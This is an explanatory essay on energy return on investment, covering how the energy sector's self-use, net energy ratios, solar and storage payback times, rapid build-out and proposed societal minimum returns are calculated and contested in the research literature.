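The energy sector's share of the economy is smaller when measured in money than in energy. Dupont and colleagues estimate from the OECD's input-output tables for 2015 that the sector produced 6 percent of world GDP. The share was 3 to 4 percent in the United States, Japan and the largest economies of western Europe, 6 percent in China, 9 percent in Canada and 13.5 percent in Russia. These figures are slightly too high, because the tables combine electricity and gas with water supply, sewerage and waste. Other estimates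 for the world range from 4 to 8 percent.

The energy sector's 6 percent of GDP and its 11 percent of energy (9.8 percent direct and 0.8 percent indirect) measure largely different things. A sector's contribution to GDP is its value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other businesses, which pays for wages, profits and the use of equipment. Fuel that the energy sector produces and burns itself adds nothing to its sales. At the model's average price of about $15 per gigajoule, the 41.2 EJ of direct inputs would have been worth $0.6 trillion, or 0.9 percent of world GDP. A tenth of the world's energy is worth so little because all the energy sold in a year costs only about 8 percent of GDP.

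A large energy sector can even be a sign that energy is easy to get. A country with cheap oil and gas earns big profits from exporting them, and those profits count as value added. This is a more likely explanation for Russia's 13.5 percent than difficulty in extracting its gas.

The energy sector uses 11 percent of the world's energy, but it has only 6.5 percent of the equipment and buys about 1 percent of the goods and services that other businesses produce.

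If the energy sector burned half its gross output instead of a tenth, it would have to produce 1.8 times as much to deliver the same energy to everyone else. If each unit of gross output still needed the same workers and equipment, the sector's cost would rise from 6 percent of today's GDP to about 11 percent, which would be painful but far less than half of GDP. The cost could rise further if the return fell because each unit needed more equipment, as with deeper wells. The energy return alone can't distinguish between these two cases.

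### Energy the sector takes from itself

For the world as a whole, all the fuel and electricity that the energy sector uses comes from the sector itself. The choice between the internal, standard and external formulas, which gave such different returns for a single gas field, therefore has an even larger effect here:

| Formula | Calculation (EJ) | Energy return |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 422.1 / 44.7 | 9.4 |
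| Standard | 380.9 / 44.7 | 8.5 |
| External | 380.9 / 3.5 | about 107 |

The return of 107 comes from treating the world's energy sector as a single producer and counting its direct energy use as a production loss. Norway and Cavalié do the same for American oil and gas. Dupont and colleagues also call their approach external, but they apply it to individual sites. In their reading of the IEA's figures, the accounts omit gas that a field burns on site but include gas that a refinery buys from the field. The return therefore depends partly on who owns each facility. If the refinery stood on the gas field and took its fuel directly, the counted inputs would fall even though the same amount of gas was burned.

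Norway and Cavalié find large differences between the formulas in real industries. For American oil and gas between 1919 and 2007, the external return was 1.4 times the standard one in years of heavy investment, such as 1982, and more than five times as high in the early decades. (A fivefold gap means that direct energy was at least four-fifths of all inputs, which is more than the 30 to 60 percent they report.) They also recalculated returns for Chinese fossil fuels from 1995 to 2010:

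| Chinese industry | Standard return | External return |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 10–14 | 35–95 |
| Coal | 25–35 | 85–220 |

The returns fall over the period under both formulas. Norway and Cavalié expect gaps between internal and external returns to matter more for a whole society, but the two returns imply the same surplus in the world model (377 EJ), as they did for the gas field.

Their argument is stronger when energy producers supply one another. For example, suppose two producers each need equipment with 1 unit of embodied energy. The first extracts 19 units, burns 9 and delivers 10. The second extracts 21, burns 1 and delivers 20. Together they deliver 30 units for 2 units of energy embodied in equipment, so their joint external return is 15. If the second producer instead supplies the 9 units the first burns, the first can deliver all 19 units it extracts and the second delivers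 11, so the total is still 30.

The first producer's return is 19 if the accounts ignore the transfer and 1.9 if they count the 9 units in full as an input. Neither figure is consistent with a joint return of 15. Norway and Cavalié instead count the energy used to produce the 9 units, known as embodied energy. Since the second producer has a return of 20, this is 9 divided by 20, or 0.45. Adding it to the first producer's other input of 1 unit gives a return of 19 divided by 1.45, or 13.1. The second producer's return remains 20, and the average, weighted by inputs, is 15. For producers that buy energy from each other, this is the only one of the three methods that gives individual returns consistent with the joint return.

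It is harder to settle whether the energy a producer uses itself is a real cost. Hall and Graham Palmer, among others, argue that it is, because the producer could have sold that energy. Norway and Cavalié accept that it is an economic cost, but reply that forgone revenue is not an energy investment. Aramendia and colleagues worry that the external formula yields enormous returns for self-sufficient producers and so obscures how much energy they need.

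Both return ratios can exaggerate how much a change in the energy sector's own energy use affects the surplus. If the world's energy sector halved its direct energy use, it could deliver about 5 percent more energy from the same equipment. The external return would also rise by 5 percent, to 113, but the internal return would nearly double, to 17.5. If the sector instead halved its indirect inputs, the surplus would grow by only half a percent, but the external return would double and the internal return would rise by 4 percent. Subtracting energy inputs from output is therefore a safer way to measure the surplus than comparing ratios.

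### What is left after the whole economy's needs

The net energy ratio extends such a subtraction to the rest of the economy. Fagnart and Germain introduced the ratio in 2016, and Dupont and colleagues first estimated it for the world.

Take 100 units of energy, and suppose that everything the energy sector does not use directly goes into making goods. The energy sector uses 9.8 units, which leaves 90.2. Of every dollar's worth of goods made with this energy, businesses use up 47 cents' worth as materials, parts and services, and another 9 cents' worth replaces worn-out equipment. These goods account for 56 percent of the 90.2 units, or 50.5. The energy sector's own purchases take another 0.8. The remaining 38.9 units go into goods that people can consume or invest in new capacity, so the net energy ratio is 39 percent. As a formula,

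net energy ratio = (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*) − *i*

where *q* is the share of energy that the energy sector uses directly, *w* the share of other goods that production uses up and *i* the share of energy embodied in the energy sector's purchases.

If *w* were zero, meaning that making goods used up no other goods, the formula would simplify to 1 − *q* − *i*. That equals 1 − 1/*R*, the surplus implied by the energy return. In any real economy *w* is well above zero, so the net energy ratio is a better guide to the reinvestable surplus than the energy return is.

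It also shows how little the energy return matters at its present level. Doubling the return from 9.4 to 18.8 would increase the goods left over by about 7 percent, and halving it to 4.7 would reduce them by 13 percent. If businesses needed a fifth less material and equipment to make the same goods, the goods left over would increase by 26 percent.

Dupont and colleagues also divide the economy's total output by everything that production uses up, a ratio analogous to the energy return, and get 1.64. For every unit used up, 0.64 units are left after replacing it.

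The 39 percent is less reliable than this calculation makes it look, because it depends on how often businesses sell to one another. Suppose a miller uses 50 units of energy to make flour and sells it for $50 to a baker, who uses another 50 units to bake bread worth $100. Their sales total $150, and a third of that is flour the baker uses up. Under Dupont and colleagues' method, a third of the energy therefore counts as going into running needs. If the miller and the baker merge and make the same amount of bread, the sale of flour disappears from the accounts, and all 100 units seem to go into bread.

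The same thing happens on a world scale. If everything outside the energy sector were a single business with no internal sales, the model's data would give a net energy ratio of 74 percent instead of 39 percent. The energy sector, including the energy used by its suppliers, would take 11 percent, and replacing other businesses' equipment would take 15 percent.

Dupont and colleagues found that the net energy ratio is sensitive to how much businesses buy from one another. These purchases make up about 50 percent of output worldwide, 43 percent in the United States and 61 percent in China. When they raised the world figure from 40 to 60 percent, the ratio fell from 47 to 31 percent. Some of the difference between countries is real, since factories need more materials than law firms do, but some may only reflect how businesses divide the work among themselves.

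The quantity of goods left over does not depend on the number of sales. It is about $95 trillion a year in 2010 dollars with either ratio, if all the energy outside the energy sector goes into making goods. How fast an economy can grow depends on this quantity and on how much equipment is needed to produce it, so the effect on growth is the same whether the percentage is 39 or 74.

### What people use now and what machines would use

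Neither ratio accounts for the energy consumers use directly, such as for heating homes and driving cars. In 2018, this was 144.1 EJ, or 34 percent of gross output. Dupont and colleagues label it private and public consumption, but the number is the sum of all energy used in homes and 46 percent of the energy used in transport. The same method gives 32 percent with the UN balance for 2022.

Dupont and colleagues' summary, that only 39 percent of energy contributes to consumption and growth, is true only of a hypothetical world in which consumers use no energy directly. The following table divides up the energy that the model's economy actually used in 2018, assigning energy to goods at the model's average of 1.7 megajoules per dollar.

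| Use of energy | EJ | Share of gross output |
|---|---|---|
| Energy sector's direct use | 41.2 | 9.8% |
| Homes and consumers' transport | 144.1 | 34.1% |
| Materials, parts and services that businesses use up | 114.6 | 27.2% |
| Goods and services for consumers and government | 90.5 | 21.4% |
| Replacing worn-out equipment | 21.4 | 5.1% |
| Net investment | 10.2 | 2.4% |

Net investment used 2.4 percent of the world's energy, or about 5 percent counting the energy used by suppliers. It amounted to $5.9 trillion, or 8 percent of world GDP. Total investment was three times as large, at 25 percent of GDP, but two-thirds of it only replaced worn-out equipment. The world therefore reinvested a small part of what it could have. The reason was consumption, since the energy sector took only a tenth of the energy.

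If the same factories had made equipment instead of consumer goods, net investment would have been about $58 trillion, ten times the actual amount. The energy that households used directly would not have added to this at first, because there were no spare factories to use it. Once the economy had built those factories, net investment could have reached the $95 trillion. Both figures are upper limits, because they assume that people consume nothing and that factories making consumer goods, including food, can make equipment instead.

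A fully automated economy could get closer to these ceilings without people having to cut their direct energy use. If energy output grew tenfold while that use stayed at 144 EJ, its share would fall from 34 percent to a little over 3 percent.

Machines that did people's work would need energy too. In the model, workers' food, heating and commuting count as consumption, while electricity for a robot or a data centre counts as a running cost of the business that uses it, so replacing workers with machines would raise the energy needed per dollar of goods. The machines could use 144 EJ a year, as much as consumers now use directly, before cancelling out the energy saved by not supplying households.

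That would be far more than computing uses today. Data centres used about 2 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Electricity is about a fifth of final energy, so data centres used around half a percent of all energy, less than a sixtieth of what consumers use directly. In the United States they used 7 percent of the electricity, and the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* attributes about half of that year's growth in American electricity demand to them.

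Replacing the machines could take more of the economy's output than powering them. Dupont and colleagues assume that equipment outside the energy sector lasts 20 years on average, which is long for a computer or a heavily used robot. If the average fell to 10 years and the economy needed the same amount of equipment, replacement would take 17 cents of every dollar of goods instead of 9. The goods left for consumption and growth would fall by a fifth, more than if the energy return halved.

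## Whether the global energy return is falling or rising

Extracting oil and gas takes more energy than it used to, while building solar panels and wind turbines takes less. Researchers disagree about which trend will dominate. Their projections for the middle of this century range from a return of about 3 for the whole energy system to more than 16 for electricity alone. Much of the gap comes from old data on solar power and different assumptions about storage, and some of it comes from comparing annual returns with lifetime ones.

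### Depletion of oil and gas

Companies usually extract the easiest oil and gas first, so later wells take more energy per barrel unless techniques improve enough to compensate. Court and Fizaine estimate that techniques have not improved enough since the 1940s.

It is hard to tell from past trends how far the decline will go. *Implications of net energy-return-on-investment for a low-carbon energy transition* (King and van den Bergh, 2018) includes a pessimistic case in which the return of oil and gas falls in a straight line from 35.4 in 1971 to about 7 in 2050. The slope comes from estimates for 1992 to 2006. The line would reach 1 in 2067, so the trend can't continue for long after the modelled period.

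Nakaya and Matsushima (2025), in *Oil Peak and the Decline of Net Energy*, project that oil's return will fall below 1 by 2081, forty years after production peaks. They use an extended return, which also counts the energy needed to transport and use the fuel, including the energy that goes into cars and roads. They adapt the equations ecologists use for predators and prey, treating oil in the ground as the prey and the equipment for producing and using it as the predator. Each year the equipment consumes some oil, part of that energy goes into building new equipment, and a fixed fraction of the old equipment wears out. They fitted the model to data for 1965 to 2012.

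The decline follows from the model's equations rather than from evidence about wells. The model sets the return equal to a constant multiplied by the amount of oil left, so the return must halve by the time half the oil is gone, however drilling techniques change.

In this model, a return of 1 means that the energy going into new equipment just matches wear and tear, so the stock of equipment peaks in that year by definition. The rest of the oil's energy still goes to other users or escapes as heat, so oil has not stopped supplying net energy, contrary to Nakaya and Matsushima's conclusion. The model gives a date at which the oil industry, with its cars and roads, would start to shrink.

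Depletion also matters less if the world mostly stops burning oil and gas. Sahin, Solomon and colleagues (2024), in *Systemwide energy return on investment in a sustainable transition towards net zero*, calculated the return of the world's power sector in nine scenarios up to 2050, then repeated the calculation with a steeper decline for oil and gas. The steeper decline lowered the return by almost 6 points in a scenario that continues current government policies, but hardly changed it in the scenarios that end with entirely renewable electricity.

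### Cheaper solar and wind power

The evidence that renewables are improving is stronger. Diesendorf and Wiedmann (2020), in *Implications of Trends in Energy Return on Energy Invested (EROI) for Transitioning*, conclude that wind and solar power generally have returns of at least 10, and that these returns are rising. They cite figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency showing that, between 2010 and 2018, the average cost of a solar farm fell from $4,621 to $1,389 per kilowatt of capacity, and its average output rose from 14 to 18 percent of the maximum. They also cite Görig and Breyer, who found that the energy needed to make a solar power system falls by 14 percent each time the world's cumulative capacity doubles. At that rate, ten doublings would cut it by almost four-fifths.

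Prices give a rough estimate of how this changed the payback time. Slameršak, Kallis and O'Neill (2022), in *Energy requirements and carbon emissions for a low-carbon energy transition*, estimate that energy equipment embodies about 4.5 megajoules per dollar. At that rate, a kilowatt of solar capacity took 5.8 megawatt-hours (MWh) to build in 2010 and 1.7 in 2018, and its payback time fell from almost five years to 13 months. Part of the price drop came from cheaper labour and larger factories, so the energy needed probably fell by less than this.

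Newer estimates nevertheless agree with the later figure. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck 2026) puts the energy embodied in a solar installation at 1.7 to 2.7 MWh per kilowatt, and cites payback times of 0.9 to 1.1 years from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE. If the panels last 25 years, those payback times imply a lifetime energy return of 23 to 28.

Studies that follow the supply chain further back find a higher energy input for solar panels. Beck cites recent studies that put it at 3.8 to 4.1 MWh per kilowatt of capacity. At the world-average output of 2018, panels would repay that energy in about two and a half years and produce about 10 times as much over 25 years. A payback time of one to two and a half years therefore seems a fair range for solar panels without storage.

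Many pessimistic projections assume much lower energy returns. Diesendorf and Wiedmann trace several of them to a 2014 review by Hall and others, which averaged results from 45 publications spanning several decades. Averaging over such a long period may matter little for a mature technology such as hydropower, but for solar power it mixes today's panels with older ones that took several times as much energy to make. Diesendorf and Wiedmann also describe a Swiss study by Ferroni and Hopkirk that put the energy return of solar power at 0.82. Raugei and others corrected the study's errors, updated its old data, and got a return about ten times as high.

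### Projections for a move to renewables

Capellán-Pérez, de Castro and Miguel González (2019), in *Dynamic Energy Return on Energy Investment (EROI) and material requirements in scenarios*, project one of the steepest declines in the global energy return. Their model of the world economy uses the weight of the steel, copper and other materials in each megawatt of solar or wind capacity to calculate the energy needed to produce them, and counts that energy in the year of construction.

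By one estimate, the energy return of the whole energy system fell from about 16 in 1995 to 12 in 2015. If renewables supply nearly all electricity by 2060, the return is projected to drop to about 3 around 2055 and then recover to about 5. At the low point, the world would have to produce 35 percent more energy to meet the same needs. If renewables supply only half the electricity, the projected return is still about 10 in 2060.

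The starting value of 12 is closer to Dupont and colleagues' 9.4 than it looks. Capellán-Pérez and colleagues multiply the energy inputs by the ratio of final to primary energy, which is 0.7 in their example. At that ratio, the starting value would be about 8 without this step.

Because they hold the returns of fossil fuels constant, the projected fall comes from adding solar and wind power rather than from depletion. They acknowledge that the returns they use for solar and wind are at the low end of published estimates. In their fast scenario, solar power becomes a clear net supplier of energy only towards 2060. Diesendorf and Wiedmann, however, cite a study by Dale and Benson which found that the solar industry began to deliver more energy than it used soon after 2010.

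King and van den Bergh modelled an IEA and IRENA scenario for keeping global warming below 2°C, using two sets of energy returns. The optimistic set uses 25 for solar power and 18 for wind, while the pessimistic set, which includes an allowance for storage, uses 4 and 5. With the optimistic values, the share of energy left after the energy sector's own needs falls from 94.0 percent in 2014 to 91.5 percent in 2050, which corresponds to a drop in the overall return from 17 to 12. With the pessimistic values, the share falls from 93.3 to 82.9 percent and the return from 15 to 6.

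Their best-known result is that net energy per person would fall by 24 to 31 percent by 2050. Most of that fall would happen even if the energy return stayed the same, because gross energy grows by only about 4 percent in the scenario while the population grows by about a third. Gross energy per person therefore falls by some 22 percent. The lower return then reduces what remains by 3 percent in the optimistic case and 11 percent in the pessimistic one.

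Slameršak and colleagues got a similar result for 14 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C. Net energy per person falls by 10 to 34 percent at some point, mainly because the scenarios assume that people will need less energy as they use it more efficiently. The energy system itself uses about 14 percent of final energy on average between 2020 and 2030, equivalent to a return of about 7. In the long run, its return rises in scenarios that rely on wind and solar power and falls in those that rely on bioenergy and on capturing carbon dioxide from power stations, both of which use a lot of energy.

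In *The Energy-Emissions Trap*, Sers and Victor (2018) argue that a society that builds renewables too slowly must either exceed its carbon budget or run short of energy. They also look at the share of economic activity that goes into supplying energy. According to Sers, in *Against all odds?*, that share grows substantially even if renewables have high energy returns. If those returns fall as renewables spread, energy investment crowds out other investment, and economic growth slows or reverses.

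The worst outcome requires energy returns to fall. Diesendorf and Wiedmann know of no published evidence that the returns of wind turbines or solar panels are declining. The return of a whole power system could still fall if it needs more storage as the share of wind and solar grows.

Sahin and colleagues found this pattern in the power sector, where the return was about 19 in 2015. In their lowest-cost scenarios, it keeps rising until wind and solar supply about half of all electricity, because new plants replace fossil fuels and need little support. Batteries and gas storage then begin to lower it, although it stays above 16 in all nine scenarios. These figures count inputs as equivalent amounts of electricity, which makes them higher than Raugei's return of 3 for fossil electricity, so the direction of change is more informative than the level.

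### How much storage, and at what energy cost

Estimates of the storage that a renewable power system needs differ by more than a factor of 100. Diesendorf and Wiedmann cite a simulation of eastern Australia in which 470 to 490 gigawatt-hours, or about 20 hours of average consumption, were enough in addition to existing dams. Beck cites a Royal Society study, based on 37 years of weather, which found that Britain would need more than 100 terawatt-hours, or about four months of consumption. Britain has darker winters than Australia and sometimes goes weeks with little wind.

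Batteries suit the Australian case. Beck cites estimates that making a battery takes 0.3 to 0.7 MWh per kWh of capacity. If it completes one full cycle a day for 12 to 15 years, it delivers 6 to 18 units of energy for each unit invested. That range includes the 11 that Aramendia and colleagues assumed and is well above the 1.1 to 2.3 from Pulido and colleagues that made solar power look marginal.

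Batteries would be impractical for storing electricity for Britain's winter. Making 100 terawatt-hours of battery capacity would take at least as much energy as the electricity Britain uses in a century, and most of the batteries would sit idle for much of the year.

Beck calculates what different kinds of storage do to a Central European mix of 80 percent wind and 20 percent solar power:

| Storage or backup | Energy return |
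|---|---|
| None | 10.7–16.0 |
| Batteries for 1 hour | 7.1–12.5 |
| Batteries for 24 hours | 0.7–2.3 |
| Seasonal hydrogen storage | 3.4–7.7 |
| Hydrogen and batteries for 1 hour | 2.9–6.8 |
| Gas power stations (pipeline gas) | 1.2–2.6 |

The row for 24-hour batteries shows a low return because it describes a very large battery. Beck's numbers match a battery that can store 24 hours of solar output at full power, in a system that uses two to two and a half sets of batteries over 30 years. Central European panels produce about an eighth of their full power on average, so such a battery holds about eight days of output. If it held one day's average output, the same data would give a rooftop system a return of roughly 4 to 9.

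The figures for gas backup are so low that they probably include the gas burned in power stations as energy spent, which the usual definition of energy return excludes. If gas plants with a return of 3 supply a fifth of the electricity, and wind and solar with a return of 10.7 supply the rest, the combined return is about 7.

The hydrogen figures pose the most serious problem for the optimists. A return of 3.4 to 7.7 is mostly below today's return for the whole energy system, and the range includes the 4.6 that Aramendia and colleagues calculated renewable electricity would need to match fossil fuels. In places with dark, windless spells, a fully renewable power system could therefore have a lower return over the long term. Diesendorf and Wiedmann limit their conclusion about storage to regions with plenty of sun or wind, though they think such regions could supply most of the world's energy.

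Wasted output has a smaller effect on the energy return. Discarding a tenth of the output lowers the return by a tenth. Beck reports that Germany discarded 3 to 4 percent of its solar electricity in 2024 and the United States 2 to 3 percent, with 5 to 15 percent in places that have a lot of solar power.

### Why fast building lowers the annual return

In the earlier example of 100 solar panels, faster building lowered the annual return because new panels use their input energy before they produce any, even though each panel's lifetime return stayed at 10. A formula gives the size of this effect at any steady growth rate.

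Suppose plants last *L* years, have a lifetime return of *R* and need all their input energy at construction. A plant that produces one unit a year delivers *L* units over its life, so it takes *L*/*R* units to build and has a payback time of *L*/*R* years.

Now let the industry grow steadily at a rate *g*. The plants in operation are those built in the past *L* years, and each year's construction is larger than the last. Adding them up shows that new plants make up a fraction *g*/(1 − e^(−*gL*)) of total capacity each year. Multiplying by the energy needed per unit of capacity gives the share of output that goes into building:

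share spent on building = (*L*/*R*) × *g*/(1 − e^(−*gL*))

The annual return is one divided by this share. At zero growth the share is 1/*R*, so the annual and lifetime returns are equal. The table shows the effect of growth when plants last 25 years, for the two payback times that recent solar data support.

| Growth per year | Share spent on building, payback 2.5 years (*R* = 10) | Annual return | Share spent on building, payback 1 year (*R* = 25) | Annual return |
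|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 | 4% | 25 |
| 4% | 16% | 6.3 | 6% | 16 |
| 10% | 27% | 3.7 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 24% | 60% | 1.7 | 24% | 4.2 |
| 40% | 100% | 1 | 40% | 2.5 |

(Growth compounds continuously here, so 40 percent in the table means that capacity is 49 percent larger after a year.)

When growth is fast, few plants are old enough to need replacing, so their lifetime hardly matters. The share of output used to build plants is then close to the payback time multiplied by the growth rate. An industry with a payback time of two and a half years uses all its output to build new plants when it grows at 40 percent a year. With a payback time of one year, this happens at about 100 percent a year.

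Growth lowers the annual energy return of fossil fuels less than that of solar power, because most of the energy inputs for fossil fuels come during operation. King and van den Bergh assume that construction accounts for 90 percent of the energy inputs of solar power but only 9 percent of those of coal, and that solar plants last 25 years and coal plants 45. Under these assumptions, growth of 10 percent a year lowers the annual return of solar power by about three-fifths and that of coal by less than a quarter.

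### Telling a temporary dip from a lasting decline

In a transition, the world has to build the new energy system while still running the old one. Suppose solar and wind plants replace the entire energy supply at a steady pace over 30 years. Each year's new plants provide a thirtieth of the total, so building them takes about 3 percent of the world's annual energy if their energy payback time is one year, and proportionally more if it is longer. The existing system already uses about 11 percent, so with a one-year payback time the two together use about 14 percent at the start, which is a return of about 7.

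The next table repeats this calculation for longer payback times and for a ten-year transition. The payback time of just over six years corresponds to King and van den Bergh's pessimistic return of 4. The last column shows the return once the old system is gone and the new one needs only replacement.

| Payback time | Return at the start, 30-year transition | Return at the start, 10-year transition | Lasting return |
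|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 | 4.8 | 25 |
| 2.5 years | 5 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 6.25 years | 3 | 1.4 | 4 |

This leaves out storage and grids, which lower the lasting return. It also assumes that the new system must deliver as much energy as the old one, although electric motors and heat pumps would need less energy to do the same work.

Even so, varying the payback time alone reproduces much of the disagreement. With a payback time of one year, the return dips and then settles far above today's level. With more than six years, it drops to 3 and barely recovers, much as in the projection by Capellán-Pérez and colleagues. In their fast scenario, the return falls from 12 to 3, then recovers to 5 after 2055 as construction slows down, so the fall from 12 to 5 would last. Part of this lasting fall is due to intermittency, since the low point was 6 instead of 3 when they treated wind and solar plants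 as able to run on demand.

The annual energy return just after a rapid build-out overstates the lifetime return. If the world built all its solar panels in ten years and each lasted 25, it would have almost none to replace for the next 15. The annual return would rise above the lifetime return, then fall as the first panels wore out and had to be replaced.

The difference between annual and lifetime figures also explains part of the gap between the projections. Sahin and colleagues report returns above 16 when they spread the energy used for construction over each plant's life. When they instead counted that energy in the year of construction, as Capellán-Pérez and colleagues do, the return fell much lower during rapid building, though never below 5. This lower return is for electricity alone, but it is much closer to 3 than 16 is.

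Diesendorf and Wiedmann accept that a rapid transition could temporarily push the whole system's return to low levels and draw resources from the rest of the economy. Quiggin (2021), in *Energy return*, argues that the ratio would matter only if construction used a major part of the world's energy, and that it doesn't. The scenarios of Sahin and colleagues suggest that construction's share could stay small. Those with the most solar power reach 20 to 26 terawatts of panels by 2050, an average addition of less than one terawatt a year, not counting replacements. At 1.7 to 4.1 MWh per kilowatt, adding a full terawatt a year would take 6 to 15 EJ annually, or 1.5 to 3.5 percent of the world energy sector's output in 2018.

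The dip is temporary only because construction eventually slows. If an economy kept expanding its energy supply by 24 percent a year, with a payback time of two and a half years, it would use 60 percent of its energy to build new plants for as long as that growth lasted.

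## Claims that a society needs a minimum energy return

An economy that spent 60 percent of its energy on building new power plants would have an annual energy return of 1.7. That is lower than every minimum researchers have proposed for a society. These minimums range from 3, at which oil can just support its own delivery and use, to 20 or more for a high standard of living.

By the net energy formula, a minimum of 3 means that a society needs two-thirds of its gross energy output for everything except getting energy, and a minimum of 20 means that it needs 95 percent. A small change in the share a society needs therefore changes a high minimum a lot. If a society with a minimum of 20 could manage on 90 percent of its gross output instead of 95, its minimum would fall to 10.

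### Oil that supports its own use

Hall, Balogh and Murphy (2009), in *What is the Minimum EROI that a Sustainable Society Must Have?*, estimate a minimum energy return of about 3 for oil at the wellhead. Society also needs energy to refine and ship the oil, and to build and maintain the trucks and roads that make it useful. If this takes about two-thirds of the energy in each barrel, extraction can use no more than the remaining third, so the minimum return is about 3.

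Later writers often attribute higher figures to the same researchers. Dupont and colleagues cite 5 as the return needed to maintain civilisation, and call it an educated guess. Court and Fizaine (2023), in *EROI minimum et croissance économique*, list 3, 5, and a range of 12 to 14 for growth in a modern capitalist economy, and note that no explicit calculation supports the 5. They are just as sceptical of the minimum of 7 that Weißbach and colleagues proposed for rich countries. Hall's group also drew a pyramid of the tasks that oil can support at each return. Its caption, reproduced in Energy Skeptic's *How much net energy return required to prevent collapse?*, calls the higher values "increasingly speculative".

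The figure of 3 has a clear physical basis, but it applies only to oil and mostly to one use. Electricity from a panel on a factory roof needs no refinery or tanker. If delivery and use took a fifth of the panel's energy, instead of the two-thirds they take for oil, its minimum return would be 1.25. Another source could also supply the energy for building roads. A wellhead return below 3 would mean that oil could no longer support its own use, but would not by itself show that a society would fail.

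### The correlation with human development

The highest minimums come from comparing countries. In *Energy, EROI and quality of life*, Lambert, Hall and colleagues (2014) compared estimates of national energy returns and energy use per person with measures of well-being, including literacy, access to clean water, the share of children who are underweight, and the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Countries with higher returns generally did better, but Lambert and colleagues found no further improvement above a return of 20, or energy use of 150 gigajoules per person.

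A single threshold is hard to extract from this. The paper's summary also links returns below 25 to a poor or moderate quality of life, and puts the threshold of well-being at 20 to 30. A country with a return of 22 would be past the point where improvement stops but still in the range for a poor or moderate life. From the same results, Court and Fizaine take a minimum of 15 for an HDI of 0.7, while Dupont and colleagues report that nearly all countries with an HDI above 0.75 have returns above 20. The relationship is a gradual curve, so the minimum depends on what one counts as a decent life.

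The larger problem is how Lambert and colleagues calculate the return. As Dupont and colleagues explain, they divide the energy a country can produce or import for a dollar by the energy it uses to generate a dollar of GDP. This equals GDP divided by total spending on energy. A country's return is therefore 20 if it spends 5 percent of its GDP on energy, and 10 if it spends 10 percent.

Two countries could import all their energy from the same wells at $10 per gigajoule and still have different returns by this method. If the first uses 5 megajoules per dollar of GDP and the second uses 10, their returns are 20 and 10, although the energy was equally hard to get in both cases. The difference comes entirely from how much GDP each country produces per unit of energy.

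Rich countries tend to spend a smaller share of their income on energy. Since income is also part of the HDI, the two measures would be correlated even if energy returns had no effect on health or education. The correlation therefore can't show that a physical return below 20 would make people worse off.

### Energy spending and American growth

Fizaine and Court (2016), in *Energy expenditure, economic growth, and the minimum EROI of society*, used the history of economic growth to look for a minimum energy return. They estimated how much the United States and the world spent on energy from 1850 to 2012. Growth was slow when this spending was high relative to GDP, as it was between 1850 and 1945, and when spending jumped in 1973–74 and 1978–79. Growth was fast between 1945 and 1973, when spending was low or falling.

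For 1960 to 2010 they also had annual American data on investment, population and unemployment, so they could separate the effect of energy spending from those of the other three. They estimate that growth stops when energy spending passes 11 percent of GDP, which they convert into a minimum return of about 11. They calculate that the average price of energy could double before the country reached this limit. This implies that spending was around 5.5 percent of GDP, assuming people would buy the same amount of energy at the higher price.

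The two limits are both 11 by coincidence. In the 2023 review's formula, the return is one plus the energy industry's profit rate, divided by the share of GDP spent on energy. A share of 11 percent gives a return of 9.1 if the industry makes no profit, and 11 if its profit rate is about 21 percent.

The evidence that energy spending affects growth goes beyond a simple correlation. A correlation could also arise because slow growth causes high spending, since a recession shrinks GDP and so can raise energy's share of it. Fizaine and Court checked for this with Granger tests, which show whether past values of one series help predict another. They found that past energy spending helped predict growth, but not the reverse.

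Granger tests can't show how much of a slump was due to energy prices rather than something else, such as central banks raising interest rates to fight the resulting inflation. In their 2023 review, Court and Fizaine mention that OECD economists have since found a similar pattern in the organisation's member countries, but they call the statistical evidence fragile because few recessions have followed a surge in energy spending.

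Even if high spending on energy does stop growth, a low physical return may not be the cause of that spending. Energy return calculated with the price formula fell sharply during the oil shocks of 1973–74 and 1979, which followed an Arab embargo and the Iranian revolution, although pumping a barrel took hardly any more energy.

The review's explanation of the slowdown also fits a sudden price rise best. It says that firms produce less and charge more, households cut back on other purchases, and the people who profit from expensive energy spend little of their gains. A gradual rise would give everyone time to buy more efficient equipment. The American economy grew many times larger between 1850 and 1945, even though Fizaine and Court class its energy spending in that period as high.

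If each barrel came to need twice as much equipment and labour, doubling its price, but the economy also came to use half as much energy per dollar of GDP, energy spending would stay at the same share of GDP. The estimated return would not change either, because each dollar of equipment would embody half as much energy. Fizaine and Court therefore measure something closer to the share of an economy's resources used to obtain energy than to the share of its energy used that way.

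### A model economy with four sectors

*How Does Energy Resource Depletion Affect Prosperity?* (Brandt, 2017) uses the four-sector model described earlier to find how low the energy return can fall before it becomes a burden. Brandt defines prosperity as the share of the sectors' output left for discretionary uses, such as science, entertainment and travel. That share falls as the energy sector uses more of the other sectors' output, and it falls rapidly once the net return, which counts only the energy left after the energy sector's own use, drops to about 5.

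This provides the mechanism that the comparison of countries lacks. The decline is smooth, so a minimum of 5 reflects a judgment about how much decline is tolerable, not a natural constant. According to Chevallerau, Brandt gets different minimums for different assumptions about how much output industries can absorb before prosperity suffers.

The inputs are also very rough, because Brandt took them from American data and rounded them to powers of ten. Any of them could be wrong by a factor of about three. The model is therefore better evidence for the shape of the decline than for the energy return at which it becomes serious. Brandt also found that producing materials more efficiently changes how much harm a falling energy return does, so even within the model the minimum doesn't depend only on the energy sector.

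### Why the minimum moves

Court (2019), in *An estimation of different minimum exergy return ratios required for society*, finds that the minimum falls as power stations, engines and other devices waste less. Exergy is the part of energy that can do work, so electricity contains much more of it than lukewarm water with the same amount of energy. Dupont and colleagues summarize Court's estimates of the world's minimum as just over 20 in 1900 and about 6 since the 1970s.

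A modest improvement in efficiency can produce a fall this large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society extracts 100 units of energy a year and needs 20 units of motion, heat and light outside the energy sector. If its devices are 21 percent efficient, they need about 95 units of energy, and the minimum return is 21. If they are 24 percent efficient, they need about 83 units, and the minimum is 6. Extracting a seventh more energy at the original efficiency would also lower the minimum to about 6.

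Court argues that efficiency has been harder to improve since the mid-1970s, while actual returns have kept falling. The margin between actual returns and the minimum required would then have narrowed, which could explain part of the slowdown in world growth over the past forty years. Court adds that someone still needs to estimate actual exergy returns and compare them with the minimums, so the size of the margin is unknown.

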